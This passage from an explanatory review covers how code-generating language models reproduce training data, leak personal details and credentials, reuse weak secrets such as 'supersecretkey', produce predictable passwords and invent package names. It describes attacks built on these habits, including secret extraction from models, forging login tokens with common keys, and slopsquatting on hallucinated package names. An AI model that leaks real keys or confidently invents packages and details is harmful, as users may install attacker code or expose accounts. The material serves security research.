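The same reasoning applies within a name, which usually takes several tokens. After writing "Daniel", the model may continue with the surname of any Daniel in the training data, or with a surname that no Daniel there has. Under greedy decoding, the model would tend to write the same common name for everyone. Clues in the surrounding code can also shift the probabilities, as they may have done with Shinwell's name.

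A wrong detail in an otherwise exact copy can also come from the training data. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes an output from the code model StarCoder that matched a file on GitHub except for the email address. StarCoder's developers had replaced email addresses in the training data, so the model was probably reproducing the replacement.

### Early measurements

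*GitHub Copilot research recitation* (2021) examined 453,780 suggestions that Copilot had made to GitHub employees writing Python. An automatic filter found 473 that shared a run of at least 60 words and symbols, about six lines, with the training code. Removing near-repeats left 185. GitHub then checked these by hand and discarded 144 that were repetitive patterns, standard lists such as the Greek alphabet, or code that almost everyone writes the same way. It considered the remaining 41 real quotations, which is about one in 11,000 suggestions, or one for every ten weeks of one person's use.

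None of the 41 quoted passages appeared in fewer than ten training files, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. In one case, Copilot suggested starting an empty file with the GPL, which appeared more than 700,000 times in its training data. Copilot quoted mostly near the top of a file, where headers go and where there was little other context.

Yang and colleagues found much more copying in CodeParrot, a small Python model with public training data. They generated 20,000 outputs with no prompt beyond the marker that starts a text. About 57% of the outputs contained a stretch of at least six lines identical to one in the training data. The researchers sorted by hand a sample of 381 of the 40,125 different memorised snippets. Of these, 277 contained documentation, including 216 with licence or copyright text. Snippets that appeared more often in the training data also tended to appear more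 often in the outputs (the rank correlation was 0.804).

The two studies found such different rates mainly because Copilot was usually continuing a half-written file that was unlike any other, while CodeParrot had nothing to continue and wrote what most often starts a Python file. GitHub also excluded commonplace code from its count, while Yang and colleagues included it. GitHub's rate is the better guide for a programmer in the middle of a project, though the company was measuring its own product.

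Even when Yang and colleagues prompted CodeParrot with the first line of a function, 222 of the 381 snippets they sampled still contained licence or copyright text. CodeParrot tended to finish the function and then start what looked like a new file, with its own licence. Current models are much better at stopping when a task is done, so this cause of unprompted licences has probably become rare.

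Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024), in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, compared kinds of content more directly. They collected 1,000 passages that one model in the CodeGen family could complete from 100 tokens, then tested other models with only 50. The largest Python version of CodeGen completed 471. It completed 44% (296 of 679) of the passages of ordinary code logic, 54% (7 of 13) of the licences, and 69% (93 of 135) of the passages that held data, such as dictionaries (lists of names paired with values). The result for data is fairly solid, but there were so few licences that completing one or two more or fewer would change the comparison.

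### Copying in ordinary use

Most of these experiments prompt a model with text from its own training data, which few users do. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead gave chat models 3,696 ordinary requests, such as writing a travel blog post, a film review or a tutorial. Because the models' training data isn't public, the researchers searched ten terabytes of web text for strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared in the answers. These strings made up 7% to 15% of the average answer, depending on the model.

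Text written by people matched the web less than text written by models. For short stories and simple explanations, the typical human text contained no matching string. Human film reviews had a high average because some were plagiarised. Of 135 reviews that matched the web almost completely, 101 were copies of older reviews on the same site.

None of the requests was a coding task, but the longest match from six of the nine models contained code. Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 consecutive characters of code in a tutorial on setting up a web server. Some of this code was boilerplate that many people would write identically, but other passages had distinctive variable names and comments that are hard to explain by chance.

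Aerni and colleagues acknowledge that a 50-character match may be memorised text or a common phrase, and that telling them apart is partly subjective. Models asked to write news articles copied almost twice as much when the event had happened before their training ended as when it had happened afterwards. General news style is the same in both cases, so memory probably accounts for much of the difference. Instructing Meta's Llama 3.1 models not to reproduce existing text cut their average rate of matching text from about 16% to 6%, but they still reproduced some strings of 600 to 700 characters. The models date from 2024, and the rates for current ones may be quite different.

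### What overlap can prove

Generated code may match existing code for at least three reasons: the model memorised it, convention favours writing it that way, or the user's specification leaves little choice. A recent benchmark gave every model the same specifications, which allows an unusually good comparison between them.

Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, based 186 tasks on real GitHub projects. A coding agent received a written description of what the software should do, an empty folder and no internet access, and had to build the whole project. To check for copying, the researchers split the generated code and the original into overlapping runs of 12 tokens, $G_{12}$ and $R_{12}$, and calculated the share of generated runs that also appear in the original:

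$$\text{containment}=\frac{|G_{12}\cap R_{12}|}{|G_{12}|}$$

| Model | Highest overlap on any task | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.4% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.8% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.5% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.9% | 2 | 1 |
| Eight other models | 11.1% to 33.3% | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the eight. It completed 61.2% of the tasks, more than Claude Opus 4.8 (51.9%), and its overlap with the original code never exceeded 14.4%. So, at least in most cases, a model can meet the specifications without closely matching the original. If the specifications or ordinary convention dictated the wording, Sol's code would match too. Because the models had no internet access, memory is by far the best explanation for a project with 98% overlap.

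An overlap of 20% or 30% is much weaker evidence of memorisation, since import lines, standard error handling and names fixed by the specification could produce it. High overlap didn't help the models much. On tasks where their overlap exceeded 50%, the three Claude models at the top of the table scored between 0.6 percentage points lower and 9.6 points higher than on their other tasks. A task counts as complete only if every test passes, so one badly remembered function can make an otherwise accurate copy fail.

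A model can reproduce memorised code even when its output shares little text with the original. Meeus and colleagues looked for this functional memorisation in four open models, using functions with distinctive logic that an owner might want to protect. They gave each model a function's opening line and up to 250 tokens of the code before it. For between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions, depending on the model and programming language, only the version that had trained on them produced code with the same behaviour but different text. In one example, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The trained version reproduced those values in completely restructured code that had little text overlap with the original (a BLEU score of 0.26), while the earlier version produced something unrelated.

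A text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that the behaviour test flagged. Conversely, 66.9% of functions with closely matching text behaved differently, and the text often matched because of shared boilerplate or comments. The study also shows that a plain count of matches can exaggerate memorisation. The largest model produced near-verbatim copies of 1.6% of one set of Python functions, but its earlier version had already produced copies of 1.2%, and only 0.5% met the counterfactual test.

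That test is imperfect because the later version of each model had also trained on a lot of other code. Meeus and colleagues accept that some of their results may come from better programming skill rather than memory. Better skill seems a weak explanation for the city values, which it wouldn't supply, and a stronger one for functions whose purpose is obvious from their names.

When a model's training data is secret, researchers can test for memorisation by changing the prompt slightly and measuring the effect on performance. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) expect performance to collapse suddenly if the model is relying on memorised text and to decline gradually if it has learned the general pattern. They made small, increasing changes to the prompts of 19 benchmarks and recorded the largest single drop in performance for each of eight models. StarCoder had drops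 of up to 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems in its training data, which is some reason to trust the method. Drops were unexpectedly small on Defects4J and CVEFixes, two benchmarks that researchers often suspect of having leaked into training data.

But a model may also fail on a changed prompt because it never understood the problem. A model might still reproduce text it has seen hundreds of thousands of times, such as the GPL, after small changes to the prompt. The method is therefore better suited to comparing models on a benchmark than to determining where a particular line in a file came from.

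### Reducing memorisation during training

Removing duplicates from the training data addresses the main cause of memorisation, but it works less well than this suggests. It also saves the computing power needed to train on the same text again. Carlini and colleagues found that models sometimes memorise text with only a few copies. Al-Kaswan and colleagues compared Pythia models trained with and without duplicate removal and found almost no difference. The largest pair reproduced 71.8% and 72.8% of the test passages.

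One possible reason is that Pythia's developers went through the smaller, cleaned dataset one and a half times to make up for its size, which put some repetition back. Another is that they compared whole files, so two files with different code but the same licence at the top would both stay in. CodeParrot's developers had also removed identical files, and their model still produced licences constantly. Removing repeated passages, rather than only whole files, would remove these licences but not functional copies. The functions that Meeus and colleagues found reproduced in behaviour alone had, on average, 83 near-equivalents written differently in the Python training data, against 14 for functions that the model had not reproduced.

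*Differential privacy* limits how much any one training example can affect the model. A training procedure $A$ has this property if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set of possible outcomes $O$,

$$P(A(D)\in O)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(A(D')\in O)+\delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. In practice, the training program limits how much each example can adjust the model and then adds random noise.

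Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, tried this on six code models while training them further on 25 recent Python projects. Without protection, the models memorised licences far more than any other kind of text. At $\varepsilon=10$, the weakest setting, the memorisation rate fell by about 70% for licences, almost 100% for import lines, and only about 20% for control flow (the loops and conditions that direct a program). The licence figure is based on about 21 of the 3,000 test snippets.

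The formal guarantee is too weak to explain these results. With $\varepsilon=10$, it allows one example to make an outcome up to $e^{\varepsilon}$, or about 22,000, times more likely. It is weaker still for text that appears in many examples, and Carlini and colleagues describe the method as ineffective for highly duplicated data. The cap and the noise evidently helped anyway, but a developer who relied on the same setting with different data would have only this experiment as evidence that it works.

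The protected models were slightly worse at predicting unseen code, but Catal and colleagues found no significant loss of performance on two sets of programming problems. With only six models, though, a loss could be statistically significant only if all six got worse, so the test could have missed a modest decline. They also applied the method only to a short round of extra training. Training a large model this way from the start would be a much bigger undertaking, and Carlini and colleagues say that such methods are generally slow, expensive and bad for the model's usefulness.

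The *Goldfish loss*, which Hans, Wen and colleagues proposed in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024), is simpler. Training normally minimises a score, called the loss, that adds up how badly the model predicted each token. The Goldfish version leaves some tokens out:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i} G_i\,\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

$G_i$ is 0 for roughly one token in every $k$ and 1 for the rest, and $|G|$ is the number of tokens kept. A fixed rule based on the preceding tokens determines which tokens to drop, so the same ones are dropped each time a passage recurs. The model never learns those tokens from that passage and has to guess them when it generates text.

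In the 30-token line, $k=4$ would drop about seven tokens. If the model guesses each of those correctly half the time and gives the others a probability of 0.99, the chance of reproducing the whole line falls from 74% to $0.5^7\times0.99^{23}$, or about 0.6%. In a deliberately harsh test, Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorised 84 of them word for word with the normal loss and none with the Goldfish loss at $k=4$. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. The main drawback is that the model learns nothing from a quarter of the tokens, so it needs more text to learn the same amount.

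Code may benefit less than prose from dropping tokens, because many of the dropped tokens would be brackets or repeated variable names that any competent model can fill in. If they include the author's surname, however, the model still learns that a surname belongs there and will supply a plausible one. Differential privacy could have a similar effect, since it suppresses details found in one file more than patterns found in many. Either method should make a model less likely to reveal a real person's details from a particular file, but could also cause it to replace the correct author's name with an invented one.

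## Personal details and credentials in generated code

Models also write personal details into the body of a program. In *Does Your Neural Code Completion Model Use My Code?*, Wan, Wan and colleagues (2024) describe asking StarCoder for Python code to initialise a user configuration. The request named no user, but StarCoder filled in a username, an email address, a birthday and a password.

Wan and colleagues present this as memorisation, and it may be. But StarCoder's developers replaced email addresses before training, so this one may well be invented. A field like this can hold four quite different things:

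| Value | Example | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| A real person's details | An email address and birthday from a public repository | Exposes the person. A real password or key may also let strangers into an account |
| Made-up details | A realistic address in the right format | Usually none, but the address may belong to somebody, who then gets the program's mail |
| An obvious placeholder | `YOUR_KEY_HERE` | None, if the program fails until someone replaces it |
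| A weak default | `supersecretkey` | Anyone who knows what models tend to write can guess it |

Placeholders are riskier for some *credentials* (passwords, access keys or tokens that let a program into a system) than for others. If the weather script contained `YOUR_KEY_HERE`, the weather company would reject the request and the user would have to get a real key. But when a program checks its own users' logins, no outside company has to accept its secret, so almost any string will work. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) describes a Mistral model setting such a secret to `your-secret-key`, next to a comment about using the environment (settings kept outside the code) instead. If nobody acts on the comment, the program runs normally with the placeholder as a weak default.

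### GitHub's early position

In December 2022, GitHub acknowledged on its product page for Copilot, *Your AI pair programmer*, that the training data included personal data from public code. GitHub said its internal tests had found that Copilot very rarely repeated such data verbatim. It said that any other apparent personal data in suggestions was synthesised from patterns in the training data and did not relate to any particular individual. For example, when an engineer typed "My name is Mona and my birthdate is", Copilot suggested December 12, which is not Mona's birthday. GitHub had also added a filter for email addresses in standard formats, but admitted that a determined user could get around it.

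The date in the Mona example wasn't Mona's, but it could still have come from another person's record. In *CodexLeaks*, Niu, Mirza and colleagues (2023) found that this happens. They gave Codex, the model behind Copilot, 512 prompts designed to bring out personal information and collected five outputs for each. They counted an output as a leak only if it matched between 1 and 100 places on GitHub and a manual check confirmed that the information was real. Of the 2,560 outputs, 43 (1.7%) met both conditions. Thirteen of these gave details of the person in the prompt, and the other 30 gave someone else's, often those of a person listed in the same file. Of the 15 leaked birthdays, 14 belonged to someone other than the person in the prompt.

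That rate is probably higher than the rate in ordinary use, since few programmers write prompts designed to produce personal data. But it may exclude leaks from files that people deleted from GitHub after Codex was trained.

In *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on three GPT and two DeepSeek models. They asked for code that handles personal data, along with test cases containing sample values. Per 6,000 test cases, they confirmed an average of 106 leaks from the GPT models (17.6 per 1,000) and 80 from the DeepSeek models (13.3 per 1,000). The GPT models leaked birthdays most often, at 50 per 1,000, and the DeepSeek models leaked email addresses most often, at 39 per 1,000. The GPT models leaked secret keys at a rate of 20 per 1,000, and the DeepSeek models at 15 per 1,000.

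Some of these prompts included realistic sample values, a few of them taken from earlier leaks, so a model could have copied them. When Ge and colleagues removed the samples, the models still produced about 58% of the leaks, so copying from the prompt can't explain most of them.

The similar totals for Codex and the newer GPT models (16.8 and 17.6 per 1,000) are mostly a coincidence, because the prompts were so different. Ge and colleagues also ran the *CodexLeaks* method on the newer models, which gives a better comparison. The newer models leaked identifying details, such as names and birthdays, 16 times per 1,000, compared with 28 for Codex. They leaked secrets 6.1 times per 1,000, compared with 6.4 for Codex. Newer models may therefore leak identifying details less often but secrets about as often, though the Codex figure for secrets is based on only four leaks.

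GitHub was probably right that most apparent personal data is made up. The GPT models produced an average of 1,489 values that passed an automatic check for obvious fakes, and Ge and colleagues confirmed only 7%. But GitHub was wrong to treat all the rest as fictitious. Even an invented name and address can belong to a real person by coincidence.

### Why a random key is better evidence than a name

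Most of these studies treat a match on GitHub as evidence of memorisation. That evidence is weaker when an invented value would be likely to match something by chance.

Stripe, a payments company, issues test keys with a fixed beginning followed by 24 letters and digits. There are $62^{24}$, or about $10^{43}$, possible endings. If public code contained a billion of these keys, a randomly chosen key would have about a 1 in $10^{34}$ chance of matching one of them. So if a model writes a key that was in public code before its training, copying is by far the best explanation.

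A name is much weaker evidence of memorization than a key. "Daniel Hartwell" is a plausible English name, so somebody probably has it, whether or not the model saw it in training. Birthdays are even weaker evidence, because the years from 1950 to 2010 contain only about 22,000 dates, and public code surely includes most of them in some format. Confirming that a real person has a generated birthday doesn't show that the model learned it from that person's record. The high leak rates for birthdays in both studies are therefore less convincing than the lower rates for keys.

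Several details together are better evidence than one. A model might invent a common name that matches a real person, but it is very unlikely to also invent that person's street address and phone number.

### How often models reproduce real keys

Two studies from 2024 measured this directly. *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (Huang et al.) tested Copilot and Amazon's CodeWhisperer with 900 prompts built from public code that had contained a credential. GitGuardian, a company that scans for leaked credentials, summarizes the results. *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (Nie, Xu et al.) tested five open models, each on 1,200 such files. Both studies first discarded keys in the wrong format and obvious fakes, such as those with repeating patterns.

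| Tool or model | Outputs | Plausible keys | Matched real keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 8,127 | 2,702 (33%) | At least 200 |
| CodeWhisperer | 736 | 129 (18%) | 18 |
| Five open models | 6,000 | 2,684 (45%) | 1,076 |

About 7% of Copilot's plausible keys were on GitHub, compared with 40% for the open models. This is partly because Nie and colleagues steered the models towards memorised keys, although a standard way of choosing tokens still produced 845. The most common kind they found was the Stripe test key, which can't move real money, so many of these leaks would do little harm.

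No one knows how many of the keys would still have given access to a real account. For ethical reasons, Huang and colleagues tried only test keys on live services. Nie and colleagues counted a key as real if it still worked or if they found it on GitHub, so their total of 1,076 includes both kinds.

A key that a developer has deleted from GitHub may still be in a model that trained on it, so the owner also needs to cancel the key. GitHub has since described a filter that blocks hard-coded credentials (ones written directly into the code) in Copilot's suggestions, so Copilot may now suggest them less often.

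### How to tell a memorised key from an invented one

Nie and colleagues also looked at the probabilities that one model, StarCoder2-15B, gave each token as it wrote a key. They compared 311 real keys with 311 that they could neither use nor find on GitHub.

When the model reproduced a real key, it gave the first few tokens low probabilities because many keys could follow the same code. After those tokens, usually only one memorised key still fitted, so the probabilities rose close to 1. By the tenth token, the probabilities for the 100 real Google keys were all above 0.9. For invented keys, they were scattered between 0 and 0.9 because nothing in the training data determined the next character. The model also tended to generate invented keys one character at a time and real keys in longer pieces.

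Because these probabilities multiply, a memorised key tends to come out the same on each attempt, while an invented one usually changes.

The method only works with token probabilities, which many commercial services hide. Some of the 311 keys counted as fake may have been real keys from files that no longer exist. A high probability shows that the model is very likely to produce a string, but this could reflect a general tendency rather than text memorized from one particular file.

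### Newer tests of real keys

In *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs* (September 2026), Zhao, Jiang and colleagues avoided the problem of undisclosed training data by training three small open models on code in which they had planted 100 keys for each of five services. Taking each model's most likely continuation recovered an average of 28, 30 and 44 keys per service from the three models. A more elaborate method raised these averages to 35, 35 and 49.

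The results varied a lot by service. The simple method recovered between 51 and 59 of the Google keys but only 4 to 14 of the OpenAI keys. Although the models had certainly trained on real keys, most of the plausible keys they produced were not real. In tests of the elaborate method, about 24% of the plausible Google keys were real, compared with about 2% of the OpenAI keys.

This shows that small models can memorise keys from a short round of extra training. It doesn't show how often widely used models have done so, because their developers may filter the training data and because each key makes up a far smaller share of it. So Zhao and colleagues also tested three deployed models, Qwen3-27B, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Haiku 4.5. They report six keys from these models, five of them for DeepSeek's service, each with a public match on GitHub. They did not test whether any of the keys worked.

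Those matches are weaker evidence than they would have been in 2022, because GitHub now contains a lot of code written by models. If models tend to generate the same made-up key, one model's output could match another's. It would help to know whether the matching files are older than the models.

### Keys that came from the user

Many of the credentials in AI-written code are the user's own. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched logged coding chats for secrets, using an automatic filter to remove placeholders. A manual check of 209 conversations found actual secrets in only 111, so even a purpose-built filter doesn't reliably separate placeholders from real keys. The user had supplied a secret in 84 of those 111 conversations, so the model could have been the only source in at most 27.

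SecurityBrief US reports that about 3.2% of commits made with the coding agent Claude Code leaked a secret, compared with a baseline of 1.5%. This widely quoted figure doesn't separate keys that the model copied from its context from keys that it remembered or made up. For example, an agent might read a user's key from a settings file and paste it into code that the user then publishes, which is a serious leak even though the key came from the context.

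### The same secret in a thousand programs

When a model invents a key for the user's own program, the key works, which makes it dangerous if other people can guess it. An invented key for someone else's service is less dangerous because it usually fails.

Hard-coded credentials are a common fault in generated code. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) reports that they made up 17.7% of the weaknesses detected in code in one programming language and 18.5% in another. These are shares of the weaknesses, so the share of programs affected could be much lower. The credentials often appeared in code that connects to a database.

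*Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), by the security company Invicti, measured how often the values repeat. Invicti had a range of models generate 20,656 web applications from varied prompts that asked for production-ready software. The string `supersecretkey` appeared in 1,182 of them, or 5.7%. Each model also repeated certain secrets of its own, as well as certain logins, such as `user@example.com` with the password `password123`.

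Many of these secrets were signing keys. When someone logs in, a web application often gives their browser a token that records who they are and what they may do. The application signs the token with a secret key and later accepts any token with a valid signature, so anyone who knows the key can forge a token that makes them an administrator. Invicti demonstrated this on a restaurant-ordering application written by GPT-5. The application's key was `supersecretjwt`, the one GPT-5 used most often, and Invicti used a forged token to open the administrator's dashboard.

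Invicti thinks the models are repeating secrets from their training data. That would explain why several of them use `supersecretkey`, but it explains less fully why the most common secrets differ from model to model, since the models probably trained on much of the same public code. Whatever the cause, an attacker could use a list of the most common secrets to guess those in generated code.

Invicti generated all the applications itself, so 5.7% is not the share of live websites with this key. The company sells a scanner that looks for such secrets, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem, but its dataset is public, so others can check the count.

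### Passwords that only look random

A reviewer would probably notice `supersecretkey` but might miss a predictable password of mixed letters, digits and symbols, because it looks safe. For *Vibe Password Generation*, Irregular, another security company, asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password 50 times, each time in a new conversation. The model produced only 30 different passwords, and one 16-character password came up 18 times.

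Password-strength calculators rated a typical password from Opus at about 100 bits, meaning that an attacker would need around $2^{100}$ guesses. They judge a password by its characters and can't tell how someone chose it. If $p_1$ is the probability of the most common password, $p_2$ that of the next, and so on, an attacker who tries them in order succeeds within $k$ guesses with probability

$$P(k)=p_1+p_2+\dots+p_k$$

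For a random 100-bit password, $P(1)$ is $2^{-100}$. In Irregular's sample it was 18/50, or 36%. This figure comes from a single prompt, and a password written in the middle of a long coding task would probably vary more. An attacker would also need some idea of which model wrote the password. But they could easily try a few thousand likely candidates, whereas trying $2^{100}$ would be impossible. Even with the randomness setting at its maximum, the same password came up twice in ten runs.

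These passwords also show a weakness in the token-probability test. A model that produces the same password 36% of the time must give the password's tokens an average probability of about 0.9 if it is ten tokens long, and higher if it is longer. The password would therefore look memorised under this test even if nobody had used it before.

Some model-written passwords have reached public code. GitGuardian built a classifier from patterns in model-generated passwords and ran it on 34 million passwords seen on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. It flagged 28,000 as probably written by a model, according to daily.dev, a news site for programmers. That is fewer than one in a thousand, so even a low false positive rate could account for many of them. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the passwords that models didn't write, about 17,000 of the 28,000 would be mistakes.

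Irregular also found coding agents writing passwords into configuration files while doing other jobs. These passwords were unprompted, unlike the answers to its 50 requests, which asked for a password. The agents could have run a one-line command to get a properly random password, but whether they did depended on small changes in the wording of the request. Some agents often generated a properly random password when asked to set up a "secure" MariaDB server (a common database), but could make one up when asked to set up a MariaDB server and then configure its main user. The second request doesn't mention a password, so the user may not know there is one to change.

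## Invented package names and links

The weather script stops at the line `import citycoords_lite` because Python can't find a package with that name on the user's computer. A person or a coding agent will usually try to fix this by running `pip install citycoords_lite`, which downloads whatever PyPI has under that name. PyPI is a *package registry*, a public collection of shared code that programmers install by name, and npm is its counterpart for JavaScript. If PyPI has no `citycoords_lite`, the command fails and the user loses about a minute. But if someone has published a package under that name, the command installs it, and a stranger's code can run on the user's computer, sometimes during the installation itself.

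### How slopsquatting works

*Slopsquatting* means registering a package under a name that language models tend to invent. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the word in April 2025. The word combines "AI slop" with "typosquatting", the older trick of registering misspellings of popular names. An attacker asks a widely used model ordinary coding questions, notes which packages in the answers don't exist, and publishes harmful code under one of those names. The attack succeeds when someone else asks a similar question, gets the same name and installs the package. The attacker never has to contact the victim or tamper with the model.

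Anyone with an email address can register a package name, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first uploads. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a harmless case on RubyGems, the Ruby package registry. A security engineer registered the name `arangodb` and used the package's description to warn visitors that they had not checked whether ChatGPT's code referred to a real package.

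Krishna and colleagues call an invention *natural* if the model comes up with the name and *induced* if the user's request already contains it. Induced inventions are easy to produce. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 models went along with a request to use an npm package that doesn't exist. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, a list of options and a security tip. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest rate of invention in that study, attributed another non-existent package to Microsoft, which gives the user less reason to check. The user supplied the package name in these cases, but everything the models wrote about the package was unprompted.

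### The 2024 baseline

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard measurement of natural inventions, based on 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code from 16 models. About half the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers. A language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. On average, 5.2% of the package names that the commercial models mentioned were missing from the registries, compared with 21.7% for the open models. The commercial models were all from OpenAI, and one of them, GPT-4 Turbo, had the lowest rate, 3.59%. In total, the models invented 205,474 different names.

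Many of these names came from the models' answers to direct questions about packages, not from the generated code. Only 7% of the outputs contained an install command, and import lines don't reliably give a package's name, so Spracklen and colleagues also asked each model which packages its code needed and which would help with the original question. A model that has to produce a list may add names it would never have used in a program, so the rates describe package recommendations better than they describe code.

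An attacker needs names that come up repeatedly. To test how often names recur, the researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%.

### The same prompts in 2026

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the experiment with five newer models. He ran the original prompts in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. He took package names from the import lines and install commands in the answers rather than asking the models to list them. The figures below come from the paper's fourth version (November 2026), which replaces the earlier ones.

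| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Generations with an invented name | Generations with no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
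| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the worst rate by mentions and the best by generations because it returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. About 3.1% of its remaining answers contained an invented name, which would put it in the middle of the five models. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so it might do better with normal settings.

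Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are about level with the commercial models of 2024 and that open models have caught up. The second conclusion is better supported. DeepSeek V3.2 is the only open model in the group, but the difference between its 4.8% and the old open-model average of 21.7% is probably too large to come from the change in method alone. That change could easily explain the smaller difference between the old commercial average of 5.2% and the new figures. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them.

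The 2024 figures may also be too high. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, point out that earlier methods counted modules such as `math` as inventions because they come with Python and no registry lists them. In their own tests of small models, this mistake raised the Python rate by as much as 9.4 percentage points. Churilov checked for it and found no such cases in his data. If the older study made the mistake, models may have improved less since 2024 than the two sets of figures suggest, or not at all.

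None of the five models ran as a coding agent that could look up package names. An agent could search the registry before writing an import line, or try the install command and correct the name if it failed, so its finished code would probably contain fewer invented names. But the install command fails only if nobody has registered the name. If an attacker already has, the installation succeeds and looks normal.

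### What the live checks removed

The earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. They compared names with fixed lists of packages from 2025, so they counted a package as invented if it was published after the list was made but before the test.

For the fourth version, Churilov checked every remaining name against the live registries on 7 and 8 November, using two separate lookup services for PyPI and two for npm. He treated a name as absent only if neither service found it in either of two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He also compared each package's creation date with the time of the model's answer, and still counted a name as invented if the package was created after the answer.

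The rates fell by about a fifth, though the live lookups were not the main reason. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of mentions counted as invented fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 that Churilov removed, 189 were correct import lines that his earlier method had misread, 51 were packages that already existed, 44 were names that no registry would accept, and 12 were unclear cases or spelling variants.

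Some names that look invented are correct, because a Python package can have one name for installing and another for importing. A programmer who wants the image-processing package OpenCV runs `pip install opencv-python` and then writes `import cv2`. A checker that looks for a package called `cv2` will wrongly flag the import as invented. But if the model writes `pip install cv2`, it has made a real mistake, because pip will fetch whatever package has that exact name. Churilov therefore excused a name only if it appeared in import lines and never in an install command.

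### How much depends on the question

Hillah and colleagues found no invented packages in a more ordinary set of tasks. They gave six models 189 prompts from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of Python tasks that use well-known libraries, and checked the resulting 1,134 programs. The only names missing from PyPI were `cv2` and `dateutil`, and both are correct import names for real packages.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was included in both this test and Churilov's, where about 5.1% of its Python answers contained an invented package name. At that rate, nine or ten of its answers to the 189 tasks in this test would have contained one, so finding none is unlikely to be luck. The best explanation is the difference in prompts. A BigCodeBench task usually makes clear which library to use, while Churilov's prompts often describe what a package does without naming it, so the model has to work out which package that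 is.

The rate of invented names in Churilov's data also varied with the kind of prompt. Across the five models, 2.3% of package mentions were invented when prompts were based on the most popular Stack Overflow questions of all time, compared with 5.4% when they were based on packages that had recently become popular. A programmer doing routine work with familiar libraries will probably see very few invented names, and one who asks about an obscure or new tool will see more. But 189 prompts are too few to rule out a rate of 1% in routine work, which would still matter across millions of requests.

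The rate of invented packages also depends on the model. Krishna and colleagues tested 11 models in three programming languages and found that the larger ones generally invented fewer packages. Djire and colleagues tested eight small open models, which invented from 16.1% to 47.9% of the packages they mentioned. Many people run models of this size on their own computers, sometimes to keep their code private.

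### Names that every model invents

Churilov found 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm, that all five models had invented. They make up under 5% of the 2,282 different names in his data but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models at once.

Not all of the invented names can be registered. Four are in a part of npm where only the developers of Ember, a JavaScript framework, can register names. PyPI also blocks some names, including certain close variants of existing ones. Its security team looked at an earlier, longer version of the list and said 41 of the PyPI names could be registered.

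Of the 104 shared names, 54 differ by a single character from a real package. Simple misspellings were much less common in the 2024 study, where only 13% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one and almost half differed by six or more. The two results are compatible because most invented names in the 2024 study came from only one model each, while several models are likely to make the same small mistake in a well-known name.

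### Why models invent these names

Churilov suggests two reasons why different models arrive at the same wrong name. The first is that they extend a naming convention too far. Ember has modules such as `@ember/service`, whose names look like npm package names but which are part of Ember's main package. A model that has learned how npm names usually look will write an install command for these modules. In a similar case, Claude Haiku 4.5 loaded `@opentelemetry/auto`, which doesn't exist, together with `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`, which does.

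The second is that people often refer to packages informally. Tutorials and forum posts may use a nickname or a module's name instead of the package's registered name, and AI companies train their models on much of this public text. Confusion between module and package names is partly a special case of this, since the wrong package name is one that programmers write in their import lines.

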